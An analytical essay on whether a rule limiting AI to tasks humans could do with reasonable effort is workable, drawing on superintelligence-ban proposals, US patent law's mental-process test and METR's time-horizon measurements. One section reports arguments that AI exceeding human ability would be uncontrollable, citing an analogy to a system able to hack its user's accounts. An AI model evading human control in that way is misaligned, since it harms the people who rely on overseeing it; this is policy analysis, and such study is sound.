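# Limiting AI to what humans could do: whether a human-capability baseline is a workable rule

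## What is a human-capability limit on AI?

A human-capability limit is a rule that permits an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do a task only if people could do it themselves with reasonable effort or training. The system may save people work, but it may not produce results that people could not. No law, bill or research paper appears to state the rule in exactly this form. Similar proposals and rules include bills to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most or all domains), plans to cap the computing power behind AI, and guidelines for students. People often conflate these in public debate, although they permit and forbid quite different things.

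Two words in the rule need defining before anyone could apply it. "People" needs a reference human, the person or group whose ability sets the limit, such as a typical adult, a trained professional or the best living expert. "Reasonable" needs an effort bound, the most time, training or money a human may need for a task to count as within human reach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level general AI to superintelligence, points out that humans could in theory reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and using it to solve the task. Without an effort bound, that route would count as something people could do, and the rule would forbid nothing.

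### Three everyday uses

A tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. The rule permits this because almost any literate adult could write that letter in half an hour, even though the chatbot takes seconds and may write it better than the tenant would have.

Suppose a historian has a machine translate 40,000 pages of old Dutch correspondence overnight. A competent translator could do any one of those pages, but at ten pages a day would need 4,000 working days, or about sixteen years, to do them all. Whether the one-sentence rule permits the job depends on how the job is described, which the rule does not specify. The job passes as 40,000 separate one-page translations but fails as a single overnight translation of the archive, unless the reference human is a very large team of translators.

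It is even harder to say whether the rule allows AI to predict a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. No person can do that nearly as accurately by thought or hand calculation. Biologists can, however, find the shape by experiment, for instance by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, which often takes months or years. The rule therefore allows AI to do this work if the task is defined as finding the shape and the effort bound is generous. If the task is defined as predicting the shape from the sequence, the rule forbids one of the most useful things AI does.

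Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that the regulation's objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover. If the objective is to prevent harm, a ban on protein prediction looks over-inclusive, at least for the great majority of proteins. The rule is also under-inclusive because it permits AI to write a swindler's letter to a pensioner, which a person could write as easily as a complaint about a boiler.

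### A limit on tasks and a limit on systems

Schuett groups the features of AI that a regulator might target by how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. The human-capability limit, as stated above, governs use, while most similar proposals govern what a system can do, regardless of how people use it.

A system can break a limit on tasks without breaking a limit on general ability, and the reverse is also possible. AlphaFold exceeds human ability at one task but cannot write a letter, so it would break a strict limit on tasks but not a limit on general ability. If a chatbot matched a good professional in law, chemistry, programming and Dutch, some trained person could do each thing it did, but no one person has that combination of skills. *From AGI to ASI* notes that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be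 a form of superintelligence. A regulator applying a limit on tasks could therefore approve every use of a machine that a limit on general ability would ban.

Several existing proposals come close to a human-capability limit. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests handicapping a machine until it matches human ability at a task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, to prevent superintelligence while keeping powerful tools available. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that materially advances toward superintelligence but leave narrower work such as drug discovery alone. A US bill, summarised by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would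 prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Inverted Passion's blog post *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI* would have governments test each new system on the scales psychologists use for adult cognition and block the deployment of any general system that scores above a threshold.

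Most of these proposals would still allow AI that predicts protein structures. Inverted Passion even names AlphaFold as the kind of system governments should encourage. The proposals restrict breadth of capability, often together with autonomy, so a narrow tool could exceed human ability by any amount.

One advantage of a rule about tasks is that tasks can be easier to define in law than intelligence. Schuett finds that the law can define applications precisely, and doubts that any definition of intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in all areas could be precise enough for a statute. But his examples of well-defined applications are ones a regulator can name, such as facial recognition. "Whatever people could do with reasonable effort" brings back much of the vagueness, because someone has to judge case by case what it covers.

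### How well, by whom, and in which direction

A limit on which tasks a machine may do does not limit how well it may do them. Chess is a human activity, for example, but a chess program plays it better than any human. Keep The Future Human, the web edition of Aguirre's essay, argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers can probably define a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Someone who wants to prevent machines from outperforming people therefore also needs a limit on performance, which has at least two parts. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separate speed from quality, and note that a machine with hardware slowed to human pace could still think qualitatively better than a person. The plain rule, read as a rule about kinds of task, allows both the overnight archive, which is a case of speed, and the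 chess program, which is mostly a case of quality.

A human-capability limit must also specify whose ability counts. If the baseline is what people in general can do, the tenant may have the boiler letter drafted in German, because millions of people can write German, but under a user-relative baseline a tenant who knows no German may not. The clearest example of a user-relative baseline comes from education. In *Students should only use AI for things*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham proposes that students use AI only for what they already know how to do well. Such a baseline permits more as the user learns. It also gives the most help to the people who need it least, which may be sensible in a classroom but seems much worse outside one.

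A ceiling can be confused with a minimum standard, because both use a human baseline and people call both "human-level" requirements. A ceiling keeps AI from going beyond human ability, while a minimum standard keeps AI out of use until it reaches human ability, as when a regulator allows a driverless car on the road only once it drives at least as safely as a competent person. A car that drove ten times more safely than any person would meet that minimum standard but break a ceiling on performance. A lawmaker who applied both to the same measure, with the same reference human, would permit only machines that were exactly as good as that human. A ceiling that restricted only the kinds of task AI may do would not create this conflict, since driving is something people do.

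In their safety policies, AI companies use human ability in another way. They set uplift thresholds based on how much more a person could do toward a weapon or an attack with the AI system than with the other means available to them. Here the human baseline measures added danger, so the thresholds do not cover harmless tasks, even those no human could do.

### Laws that reserve tasks to people

Existing law already follows almost the opposite principle by reserving a good deal of work for humans. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) collects American examples. A human lawyer must file court motions. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. Freight trains must carry two crew members, and commercial aircraft need a pilot and a copilot although automated systems do much of the flying. About a fifth of all jobs require some formal certification,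 and within the past year seven states passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

People can do every one of these tasks, so the human-capability limit would allow AI to do them too. In that sense the two kinds of rule are nearly opposite. An AI system that drafted and filed a motion would satisfy the human-capability limit, because trained lawyers do this every day, but it would break the law on who may appear before a court. Predicting a protein's shape fails the limit on a strict reading, but no law reserves it for a profession. A legislature could adopt both kinds of rule, and AI could then do only the tasks that people can do and that no statute reserves for them.

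The reasons also differ. Rinehart sorts the laws by whether they require a human to hold the licence, be present, make the decision, control the machine, or bear responsibility for the result. None of these requirements depends on how well the machine performs. For example, a corporate officer certifies a regulatory filing so that someone can be held accountable, and that reason would still apply if the machine were better.

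Rules that reserve tasks for people are also easier to enforce. An inspector can count the crew on a train or look for a lawyer's signature. To enforce a human-capability limit, the inspector must decide what a person could have done without the machine, and with how much training. People still dispute which work counts as a reserved task. For example, a federal court in North Carolina upheld a restriction that treats drone operators' maps and models as unlicensed surveying.

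### Why anyone would want such a limit

The usual reason for such a limit is to keep AI under human control. Aguirre argues that a general system whose abilities exceed those of people would be inherently uncontrollable, since people could neither understand nor predict it. AI Impacts, a research group, uses everyday examples on its blog. One might prefer to babysit a child who can't pick locks, or to use a human accountant rather than a very capable AI system if only the human can be trusted to be unable to hack one's accounts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that where an AI authority's abilities radically exceed those of the people it governs, several requirements of legitimate governance become impossible to meet.

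These arguments are about what a system is able to do, so they support a limit on systems much better than a limit on tasks. Telling a system to stick to certain tasks does not remove its other abilities or make it easier to control. A limit on tasks has the more modest benefit that, in principle, some person could have produced each of the machine's results and could therefore check it by redoing the work. But the limit would also exclude some results that people could check, because people can often check what they could not have found. Recovering two large prime numbers from their product may be hopeless by hand, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy, and an experiment can confirm a protein shape that no one could have predicted. The web edition of Keep The Future Human asks more directly that humans stay closely involved in what a system does, and that any autonomous system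 come with a guarantee on its scope of action, stated as a probability and backed by a reason to believe the number.

Some researchers reject the premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that AI capability will not stop at the human level, and concludes that people will need AI's help to oversee AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development, but objects to anchoring benchmarks to it. It argues that AI should also learn useful tasks outside the human domain. For anyone who holds that view, the protein is the reason to have AI, and a rule that gives it up defeats AI's purpose.

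The other reason for a limit is to keep people able to do without the machine. Young (2026), in *We need guidelines for learning and AI*, quotes the education writer Carl Hendrick on airline pilots. Hendrick thinks that automation in aircraft saves far more lives than it endangers, but he worries that pilots in an emergency instinctively reached for more automation when they often should have dropped to a lower level of automation and flown the plane. He sees the same over-dependency in novice learners who have free use of chatbots.

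A human-capability limit would have permitted the autopilot, because people can fly planes, and pilots would still have come to rely on it. People lose skills at tasks they used to do themselves, and the limit allows AI to do those tasks. It would prevent only irreversible dependence, where a society comes to rely on results that people could not produce however much they retrained.

Schneier (2026), in *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, proposes a test that addresses this worry more directly. He divides tasks into work, where only the product matters, and the gym, where the effort is the purpose. He would let a machine write a legal disclosure document, which is work, but have a student write their own essay, which is the gym. The human-capability limit treats these tasks alike because a person could do either.

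## Which human, how much effort, and with what tools?

"Reasonable effort or training" leaves at least six things open, and anyone who wants to apply the rule has to settle all of them. Written out in full, the rule might be: AI may do a task if some member of group H, after at most t hours of training and with tools K, can do it to quality q within e hours with probability p. In symbols, the rule permits a task T when

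∃ h ∈ H : Pr(h does T to quality q within e hours | training ≤ t, tools K) ≥ p

H is the reference human, and t and e together set the limit on effort. K specifies whether the baseline is unaided (human ability without AI tools) or aided (human ability with them). The rule also needs q, how well the person must do the task, and p, how often they must succeed, because "can do it" specifies neither.

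In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that unveils a "human-level" AI. A tester asks it to multiply 317 by 913, it fails, and the company explains that most people would fail too. Suppose a law set a similarly strict human baseline: an ordinary adult, with no extra practice and nothing to write on, must find the exact answer (289,421) within five minutes, nine times out of ten. Most adults could not, so the law would forbid an AI system from doing the multiplication. Loosening any one of these six settings would probably reverse that result.

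| Setting | Forbids the sum | Permits the sum |
|---|---|---|
| H, the reference human | an ordinary adult | any adult, including competitive mental calculators |
| t, training | none | 200 hours of practice in mental arithmetic |
| K, tools | none | pencil and paper |
| q, quality | the exact answer | within 10% (300 × 900 = 270,000 is about 7% too low) |
| e, time | five minutes | an afternoon, to rehearse each partial result until it sticks |
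| p, reliability | nine tries in ten | one try in twenty |

Some of these entries are guesses, and a regulator would have to test people to confirm them.

The word "some" means that the most able member of H sets the limit. A legislator who writes "adults" into the law therefore sets the limit at what the most gifted adult alive can do. Ability varies widely, and Yampolskiy notes that many people cannot work out 13 × 17, while a few have memorised 100,000 digits of pi. A limit based on the typical adult needs different wording, such as "at least half the members of H".

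Allowing more training can partly make up for choosing a less skilled person. A rule based on a qualified surgeon with no further training is close to one based on an ordinary adult with fifteen years of it. But people differ in what they can learn. Yampolskiy's example is cutting-edge research in quantum physics, which only a tiny share of people can do, and presumably no amount of training would enable everyone else to do it. Training also differs from effort because a person trains once and can then use the skill many times. If the rule counted a translator's thousands of hours of study toward every page, it would forbid AI to translate even one page of Dutch, while if it ignored training, it would permit anything an expert can do in an afternoon.

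The choice of tools is harder to settle. If the human's allowed tools include the AI system itself, the rule permits everything the system can do, since a person could do the task by asking the system. If they include last year's AI, the baseline rises every year. A law could freeze the list, say at the tools on sale in 2020, but the baseline would describe a way of working that people gradually abandon. Excluding all computers would make the baseline stricter than most people expect from "what people could do", because it would measure an accountant without a spreadsheet.

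### The 481st multiplication

Suppose that long multiplication takes five minutes by hand and that the law sets e at 40 hours, a working week. A person could do 480 multiplications in that time, so an AI system may do at most 480 in a batch. If the law instead counts each multiplication as a separate task, each one is well under the 40-hour limit, and the system may do any number.

Any numerical limit has an arbitrary edge. The 481st multiplication is no harder or more dangerous than the 480th, just as a car at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70. But this limit is easier to evade than a speed limit, because someone with 481 multiplications can send 240 in one request and 241 in the next. To stop this, the law would have to add up each user's requests over some period, and users could then share the work among friends or open second accounts. If the law added up a whole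 firm's requests and allowed 40 hours for each employee, a firm of 1,000 people could have 480,000 multiplications a week and a sole trader 480.

The limit also depends on how reliable the work must be. Suppose a person gets 99 in 100 multiplications right, and the rule requires a 90% chance that the whole batch is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting ten right in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, and for eleven it is about 89.5%. The limit would then be ten multiplications, which take less than an hour. To reach 480, the person could make only about one mistake in 4,500. They could do each multiplication twice and compare the answers, which would catch most mistakes but leave time for only 240.

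The sensible way to count depends on the purpose. Counting one at a time seems harmless for arithmetic but much less so for reading strangers' messages.

### A person with enough paper

An effort bound has to rule out working through a computer program by hand, as well as building a superintelligence to do the task. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined computation by describing how a human computer works, which at the time meant a person who calculated, often for a living. Turing's computer looks at a few symbols at a time and follows fixed instructions about what to write and where to look next. Any program that a machine runs breaks down into steps of this kind, so a person with unlimited paper and time could do all of them and arrive at the machine's answer. AI models are programs, so by this argument people could produce anything that an AI model writes or predicts.

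A language model with ten billion parameters (the numbers that developers adjust in training), which is small by current standards, does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or piece of a word it writes. At five minutes per multiplication, a person working without sleep would need about 95,000 years to produce one word.

The argument that a person could simulate a program on paper matters for tasks that, unlike writing a letter, have no human method. Yampolskiy lists several that machines can already do and that he thinks people without computers could not learn: estimating what a face looks like from a voice recording, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. In principle a person could do each of these by working through the program by hand. He means that people could not learn to do them efficiently,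 which is a claim about effort.

Yampolskiy also suggests proving that a task is out of reach by estimating how fast an average person processes information while learning it, then showing that even 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, would not be enough. As a limit on one person's effort, 120 years is about as generous as possible. At five minutes each, a person could do about 12.6 million multiplications in that time, far fewer than the language model needs to produce one word. So even a very loose limit would defeat the argument in many cases, although the law must still set one.

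A rule could set no time limit and instead say that a person following a printed copy of a program is not really doing the task. A regulator would then have to decide which procedures count as people's own, which seems harder than setting a number of hours. Long multiplication, for example, is a program that children learn by rote, yet nobody doubts that they are multiplying. Excluding only the programs that come out of AI training would not solve the problem, because training is itself a program that a person with unlimited time could carry out on paper.

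The argument does not cover tasks with a deadline. A person with pencil and paper could work out when a driverless car should brake, but not in time to prevent a crash. If a rule treated the deadline as part of the task, it would therefore forbid AI from doing some tasks even if it set no general limit on human effort.

### Why "human-level" is not a single point

Writing "human-level" into a statute would leave these same choices open. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes several meanings of the phrase, starting with cost. A system that did a person's work at a cost of ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense, but no employer would replace anyone with it. The meanings also differ on quality. Machines that gave everyone a slightly worse haircut at a tiny fraction of the price might put every hairdresser out of work.

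Human ability also varies widely within a single skill. Chess programs on home computers were about level with strong amateurs in the early 1990s, and by the mid-2000s the best programs beat everyone. For roughly fifteen years, computer chess could correctly be called "human-level" for some choice of human. In the middle of that period, the effect of a ban on playing better than people would have depended on whether the baseline was a club player or the world champion.

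Machines and people have different strengths and weaknesses. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers' progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them. If it means roughly as valuable as a person on balance, a microscope might already be superhuman, because some companies would pay more for a microscope than for a worker.

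A limit on tasks handles this unevenness better than a limit on whole systems, since a regulator can judge arithmetic separately from conversation. But most jobs mix skills. An AI system that drafts a contract might recall far more case law than any lawyer but judge the client's interests worse than a trainee. Whether a person could have written that contract "to quality q" depends on which of its qualities the regulator measures.

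### The mental-process test in US patent law

American courts have spent decades deciding what a person could do without a machine, in order to determine what can be patented. Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows inventors to patent new and useful processes and machines, but the courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. They count mental processes as abstract ideas, so no one can patent a method that a person could carry out by thinking.

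In patent law, a claim fails if a person could do what the software does, so inventors argue that no person could. AI companies would argue the opposite under a human-capability limit, because a use would be lawful if a person could do it.

Dyk (2011), writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, gave the test its best-known form in *CyberSource Corp. v. Retail Decisions, Inc.* CyberSource had patented a three-step method for detecting credit card fraud on the internet: collect information about other purchases made from the same internet address, build a "map" of the card numbers, and use the map to decide whether the purchase is valid. The court held that a person could do all of this "in the human mind, or by a human using a pen and paper". Someone could read the records from an existing database, and the map could be a list of a few transactions. CyberSource's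 own brief gave a sample with four. The last step covered any way of using the list, including simply noticing that many cards under different names had been used from one address. The company's chief executive had admitted that, before the software existed, staff could see just by looking that more than half the orders were fraudulent.

CyberSource had also claimed the same method as a program stored on a disk. The court rejected that claim too, because a mental process run on a computer is still a mental process. Dyk relied on *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), in which the Supreme Court refused a patent on converting numbers from one binary format to another. A person could do the conversion mentally, even though the method had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer.

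The court allowed pen and paper as tools, set no quality standard for the fraud detection, and considered the smallest job the patent covered. Focusing on the smallest job makes sense for a patent, which gives its owner control over every version of the method, including checking a list of four purchases on a notepad, but it would make much less sense for a permission rule. No clerk could screen ten million payments a night as a bank does, and a clerk's ability to check four of them does not settle whether the bank's use is within human reach.

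Dyk contrasted the case with two in which a person needed a machine "as a practical matter". One involved calculating the position of a GPS receiver, and the other involved turning a digital image into a pattern of dots by comparing it, pixel by pixel, with a stored mask. Nobody can do GPS positioning without a receiver. The image case is less clear, because a patient person could compare a very small image with a very small mask on graph paper. If the court had considered the smallest possible task there, as it did with the fraud list, it might have found a mental process.

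*That's Easy! I Can Do That with Pen and Paper!*, a law-journal article on the ruling, warned that the doctrine could end patent protection for software.

That would follow if judges took the pen-and-paper test literally, because a person can work through any program on paper. They avoided that result by asking what a person could practically do.

In *SRI International, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, Stoll (2019) reached the opposite result on a similar subject. SRI had patented a way to detect intruders in a computer network. Several monitors each analyse certain kinds of network traffic and report anything suspicious, and a higher-level monitor combines the reports. The combined reports can reveal a hacker who tries a few passwords on each of many machines without triggering an alarm on any of them. Cisco cited *CyberSource* and argued that people could perform these steps in their minds.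 The majority disagreed, and wrote that they "tend to agree" with SRI that the human mind "is not equipped" to do this with network monitors and packets (the small units in which networks carry data).

That one hedged sentence is nearly all the majority wrote about human ability. Their main reason for the ruling was that the patent improved how computer networks function. Judge Lourie dissented and called the claims "clearly abstract", but did not discuss the human mind. A $23.66 million jury award to SRI depended on the answer.

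The CyberSource and SRI patents both covered ways of spotting suspicious patterns in internet data, and an analyst with printed logs could do a slow, small version of either. CyberSource worded its claim broadly enough to cover almost any use of a list, whereas SRI specified the monitors, the kinds of traffic and how the reports fit together. This suggests that under a human-capability limit, companies would put a lot of work into how they describe a task.

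### From "can" to "can practically"

The US Patent and Trademark Office has to apply these rulings to new applications. In a memo of 4 August 2025, *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*, Kim (2025), a deputy commissioner at the office, told examiners in software fields that a step counts as a mental process only if a person can "practically" perform it in the mind. He warned them not to stretch the category to AI steps that no one could practically perform that way, and described the guidance as a reminder of existing practice.

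The word "practically" limits how much effort the person can be assumed to make, but without giving a number. The office's published examples give some idea of where the limit falls. According to Mondaq's *AI Patent Eligibility 2025*, the office treats sorting vectors (lists of numbers) into clusters as something a person can do mentally, but not turning a cluster of numbers into the waveform of speech. It reasons that a person could pick groups arbitrarily and assign vectors to them in their head. Arbitrary groups are useless for most purposes, so this example requires almost nothing of the quality of the result. No person could find good clusters among a million vectors.

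Lawyers also read the memo more broadly than its text. Temple Law School's *Navigating Patent Eligibility in the Age of AI* (2026) lists multidimensional matrix calculations among the things that generally fall outside mental processes. Kim's memo does not mention matrices. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight ordinary multiplications, which a schoolchild could do on paper. A language model does the same operation on a vastly larger scale, and neither the memo nor the case law gives a figure for how much work is too much to count as a mental process.

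In December 2025 the patent office encouraged applicants to submit evidence on this point. Crouch's *Subject Matter Eligibility Declarations (SMEDs) to Overcome Eligibility Rejections* (2025) describes two memos from the office's director, John Squires, on sworn statements supporting an application. Filewrapper's *USPTO’s December 2025 Guidance on Subject Matter Eligibility Declarations (SMEDs)* (2025) explains that applicants can use such a statement to show that no one could practically monitor a distributed network in their head. The examiner must then explain why the evidence does or does not overcome the rejection.

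A regulator could borrow this procedure for a human-capability limit by having experts testify about how long a translator or a chemist would need for a task. This would be slow and would favour companies that can pay for experts. Crouch notes that patent lawyers have tended to avoid expert statements, partly because they are expensive and partly because an opponent can use them in later litigation.

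### How consistent are the results?

The test is fairly predictable at the extremes. Comparing entries on a short list is a mental process, and fixing a position by satellite is not. Between those, the answer depends on how the claim is worded and who reads it. In SRI's case, the trial judge and two appeals judges upheld the patent, but a third would have struck it down.

More recent cases show that courts still disagree about what is eligible for a patent. Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, reports that in July 2026 the Federal Circuit partly reversed a trial court that had found four patents ineligible. Two months later, it struck down claims that a trial court had upheld, according to Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*. Examiners vary too, and some do not follow the office's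 AI guidance, according to Mondaq's *The Progressively Well Established Basis for AI Subject Matter Eligibility*. These disagreements concern eligibility as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about the human-mind test and do not give an error rate for it.

Several recent AI rulings depended instead on whether the inventor had improved the technology. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent, and that the speed and efficiency of ordinary machine learning do not count as a technical advance (Legal 500, *AI Patent Claims*, 2026). In February 2026 it applied the same rule against a natural language processing patent that its owner had asserted against Amazon's Alexa (Crouch, *The Recentive Ratchet*, 2026). In July 2026 it rejected claims on analysing dental images, even though some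 required training on more than 1,000 images. The Supreme Court has not changed the Federal Circuit's approach, and in November 2026 it declined to hear two more challenges (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

Patent judges can decide a case on technical improvement and say little about human ability, as the majority did in SRI's case. A regulator enforcing a human-capability limit would have to decide what humans can do, because that would define the limit.

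### Does the law need a precise answer?

A defender of the limit can reply that the law routinely uses vague standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything a reasonable driver does. Similarly, Shah (2026) argues in *Patent Eligibility Reforms Keep Chasing The Wrong Fixes* that Congress deliberately wrote section 101 of patent law broadly because any list of patentable things could soon be out of date, and that courts were always going to fill the gap. A list of tasks within human reach would presumably go out of date even faster.

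This is a good reply to the complaint that the rule has unclear boundaries. We can tell that a tenant could write to a landlord without setting a value for e, and most everyday uses of AI are probably about as easy to judge.

The comparison with the legal standard of reasonable care is less convincing for the harder cases. Jurors can judge a driver's care because most of them drive or ride in cars. Few people know how long a competent chemist would take to plan a synthesis, and still fewer know what an untrained person could manage after 500 hours of study. Courts also usually judge reasonable care after an accident, one case at a time, while a limit on AI would have to sort a very large number of requests before the system answered them.

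The law would also need a default for doubtful cases. Kim told patent examiners to reject a claim in a close call only if it is more likely than not ineligible, so uncertainty favours the inventor. A mistake there usually means someone wrongly gets or loses a patent. If a human-capability limit exists to prevent serious harm, lawmakers might want doubtful tasks to be forbidden. The rule would then forbid many harmless tasks because no one had tested whether people could do them.

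Case law could reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. CyberSource sued in August 2004, and the appeals court ruled in August 2011, after two pauses for related proceedings. A legislature could settle the question sooner for common kinds of work by specifying how many hours and which tools the human is assumed to have, just as it sets speed limits alongside the general duty to drive with care. Those limits would be as arbitrary as the line between 480 multiplications and 481, but people could look them up.

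## Can human ability be measured, and can a machine be held to it?

A legislature that wanted to write hours into the rule would first need to know how long tasks take people. Nobody keeps a table of these times for work in general. The closest equivalent comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled people to do computing tasks, times them, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. Hours of skilled work are probably the best available interpretation of "reasonable effort", so METR's experience gives a fair idea of what a regulator could measure.

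The rule also needs a way to keep the machine within the limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy have proposed building human limits into the machine, and developers of game-playing AI have tried a version of this.

### How METR times a task

METR uses its human times to calculate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its measurements, describes the method. Contractors attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is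 two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half.

The AI system then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The system should then succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

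A limit on tasks requires knowing only how long each task takes a person. The horizon would matter for a limit on whole systems, such as a ban on any system with a 50% horizon above 40 hours. Such a ban would still allow systems that can do some much longer tasks. According to the formula with β at 1, a system exactly at the limit would complete one in five tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, and would fail at one in five tasks that take a person ten hours.

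Actual success rates vary more among tasks of similar length than the curve implies. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so it treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A rule using that definition would permit both the historian's archive and the 481st multiplication. A regulator who wanted to limit the whole batch would have to define a task differently, and METR's times would then be of little use.

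### Whose hours are they?

METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If a regulator used METR's times, the reference human would be a well-educated specialist with no further training.

These specialists start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert who already knew the project would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, puts the gap at as much as tenfold. A job that takes METR's contractors 60 hours might then take an insider six. A rule with an effort bound of 40 hours would forbid the job if the reference human were a freelancer, but permit it if they were an employee who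 knew the project.

The tasks are also mostly about computing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the field and the people timed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its data doesn't include human times for a boiler complaint, a page of Dutch or a protein structure.

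None of this measures the effect of training. To find out what an ordinary adult could do after 500 hours of study, someone would have to recruit ordinary adults, teach them for 500 hours and test them. A regulator would probably use the length of degrees and apprenticeships instead. But those lengths depend partly on tradition and on who pays, and many people could learn the relevant part of a trade much sooner.

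### Few people have done the longest tasks

An effort bound would be difficult to apply to tasks that take people days or weeks, and human data are scarcest for these tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

Changing the tasks also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a law had banned systems with a horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have become illegal that month because METR had improved its test.

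*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long people take to complete tasks. METR treats each time as exactly known, although it may come from only a few people. If its contractors happened to be faster or slower than usual by a typical person-to-person difference, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A task listed at 40 hours could then really take 17 or 92 hours. AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

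The same reanalysis found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Forecasters mostly want to know how fast AI is improving, and that trend stays the same if every human time is wrong by the same factor. A legal limit would depend on the length of the horizon itself, which is much less certain.

METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages. This is defensible for estimating how long a task takes, because a contractor may give up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. But for a human-capability limit, the failures are some of the most important data, because they suggest that some qualified people cannot do the task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

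Showing that people can reliably do a task would take far more testing than METR does. Suppose a law permits a task if at least nine in ten qualified professionals can finish it within 40 hours, and a regulator wants to be 95% confident of this. If everyone tested succeeds, the regulator needs 29 people, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. That is up to 1,160 hours of skilled work, or $116,000 at $100 an hour, to approve one task. A single failure would raise the number needed to 46.

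A regulator could save money by testing a few representative tasks and judging the rest by comparison. It would then need to decide which tasks resemble each other, and companies would have a reason to argue that their tasks resemble the approved ones.

### Weaker baselines elsewhere

METR's human data are limited, but many comparisons between people and AI use even less. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between human and AI performance with confidence. They proposed a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. A regulator could adopt a similar checklist, but would still need to recruit and pay participants.

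The OECD asked experts to judge AI against tests that certify people for occupations, including practical tasks such as moving a paralysed patient. The experts found these tasks hard to rate because each one combines several abilities and the instructions were written for human candidates. An examiner can take for granted that a nurse can see the bed and hear the patient, but an expert rating a machine has to know what sensors and limbs it has.

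Asking experts how long a task would take a person avoids that difficulty, because they only need to imagine a person doing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) grouped its researchers' tasks by estimated hours of human work. Between March and October, the share that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

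This is much cheaper than timing people, and a regulator could probably classify requests the same way. But OpenAI had no legal reason to make its estimates high or low. Under a human-capability limit, a company that wanted to sell a service would have a strong incentive to estimate that a person could do the work quickly.

### A limit on what systems can do

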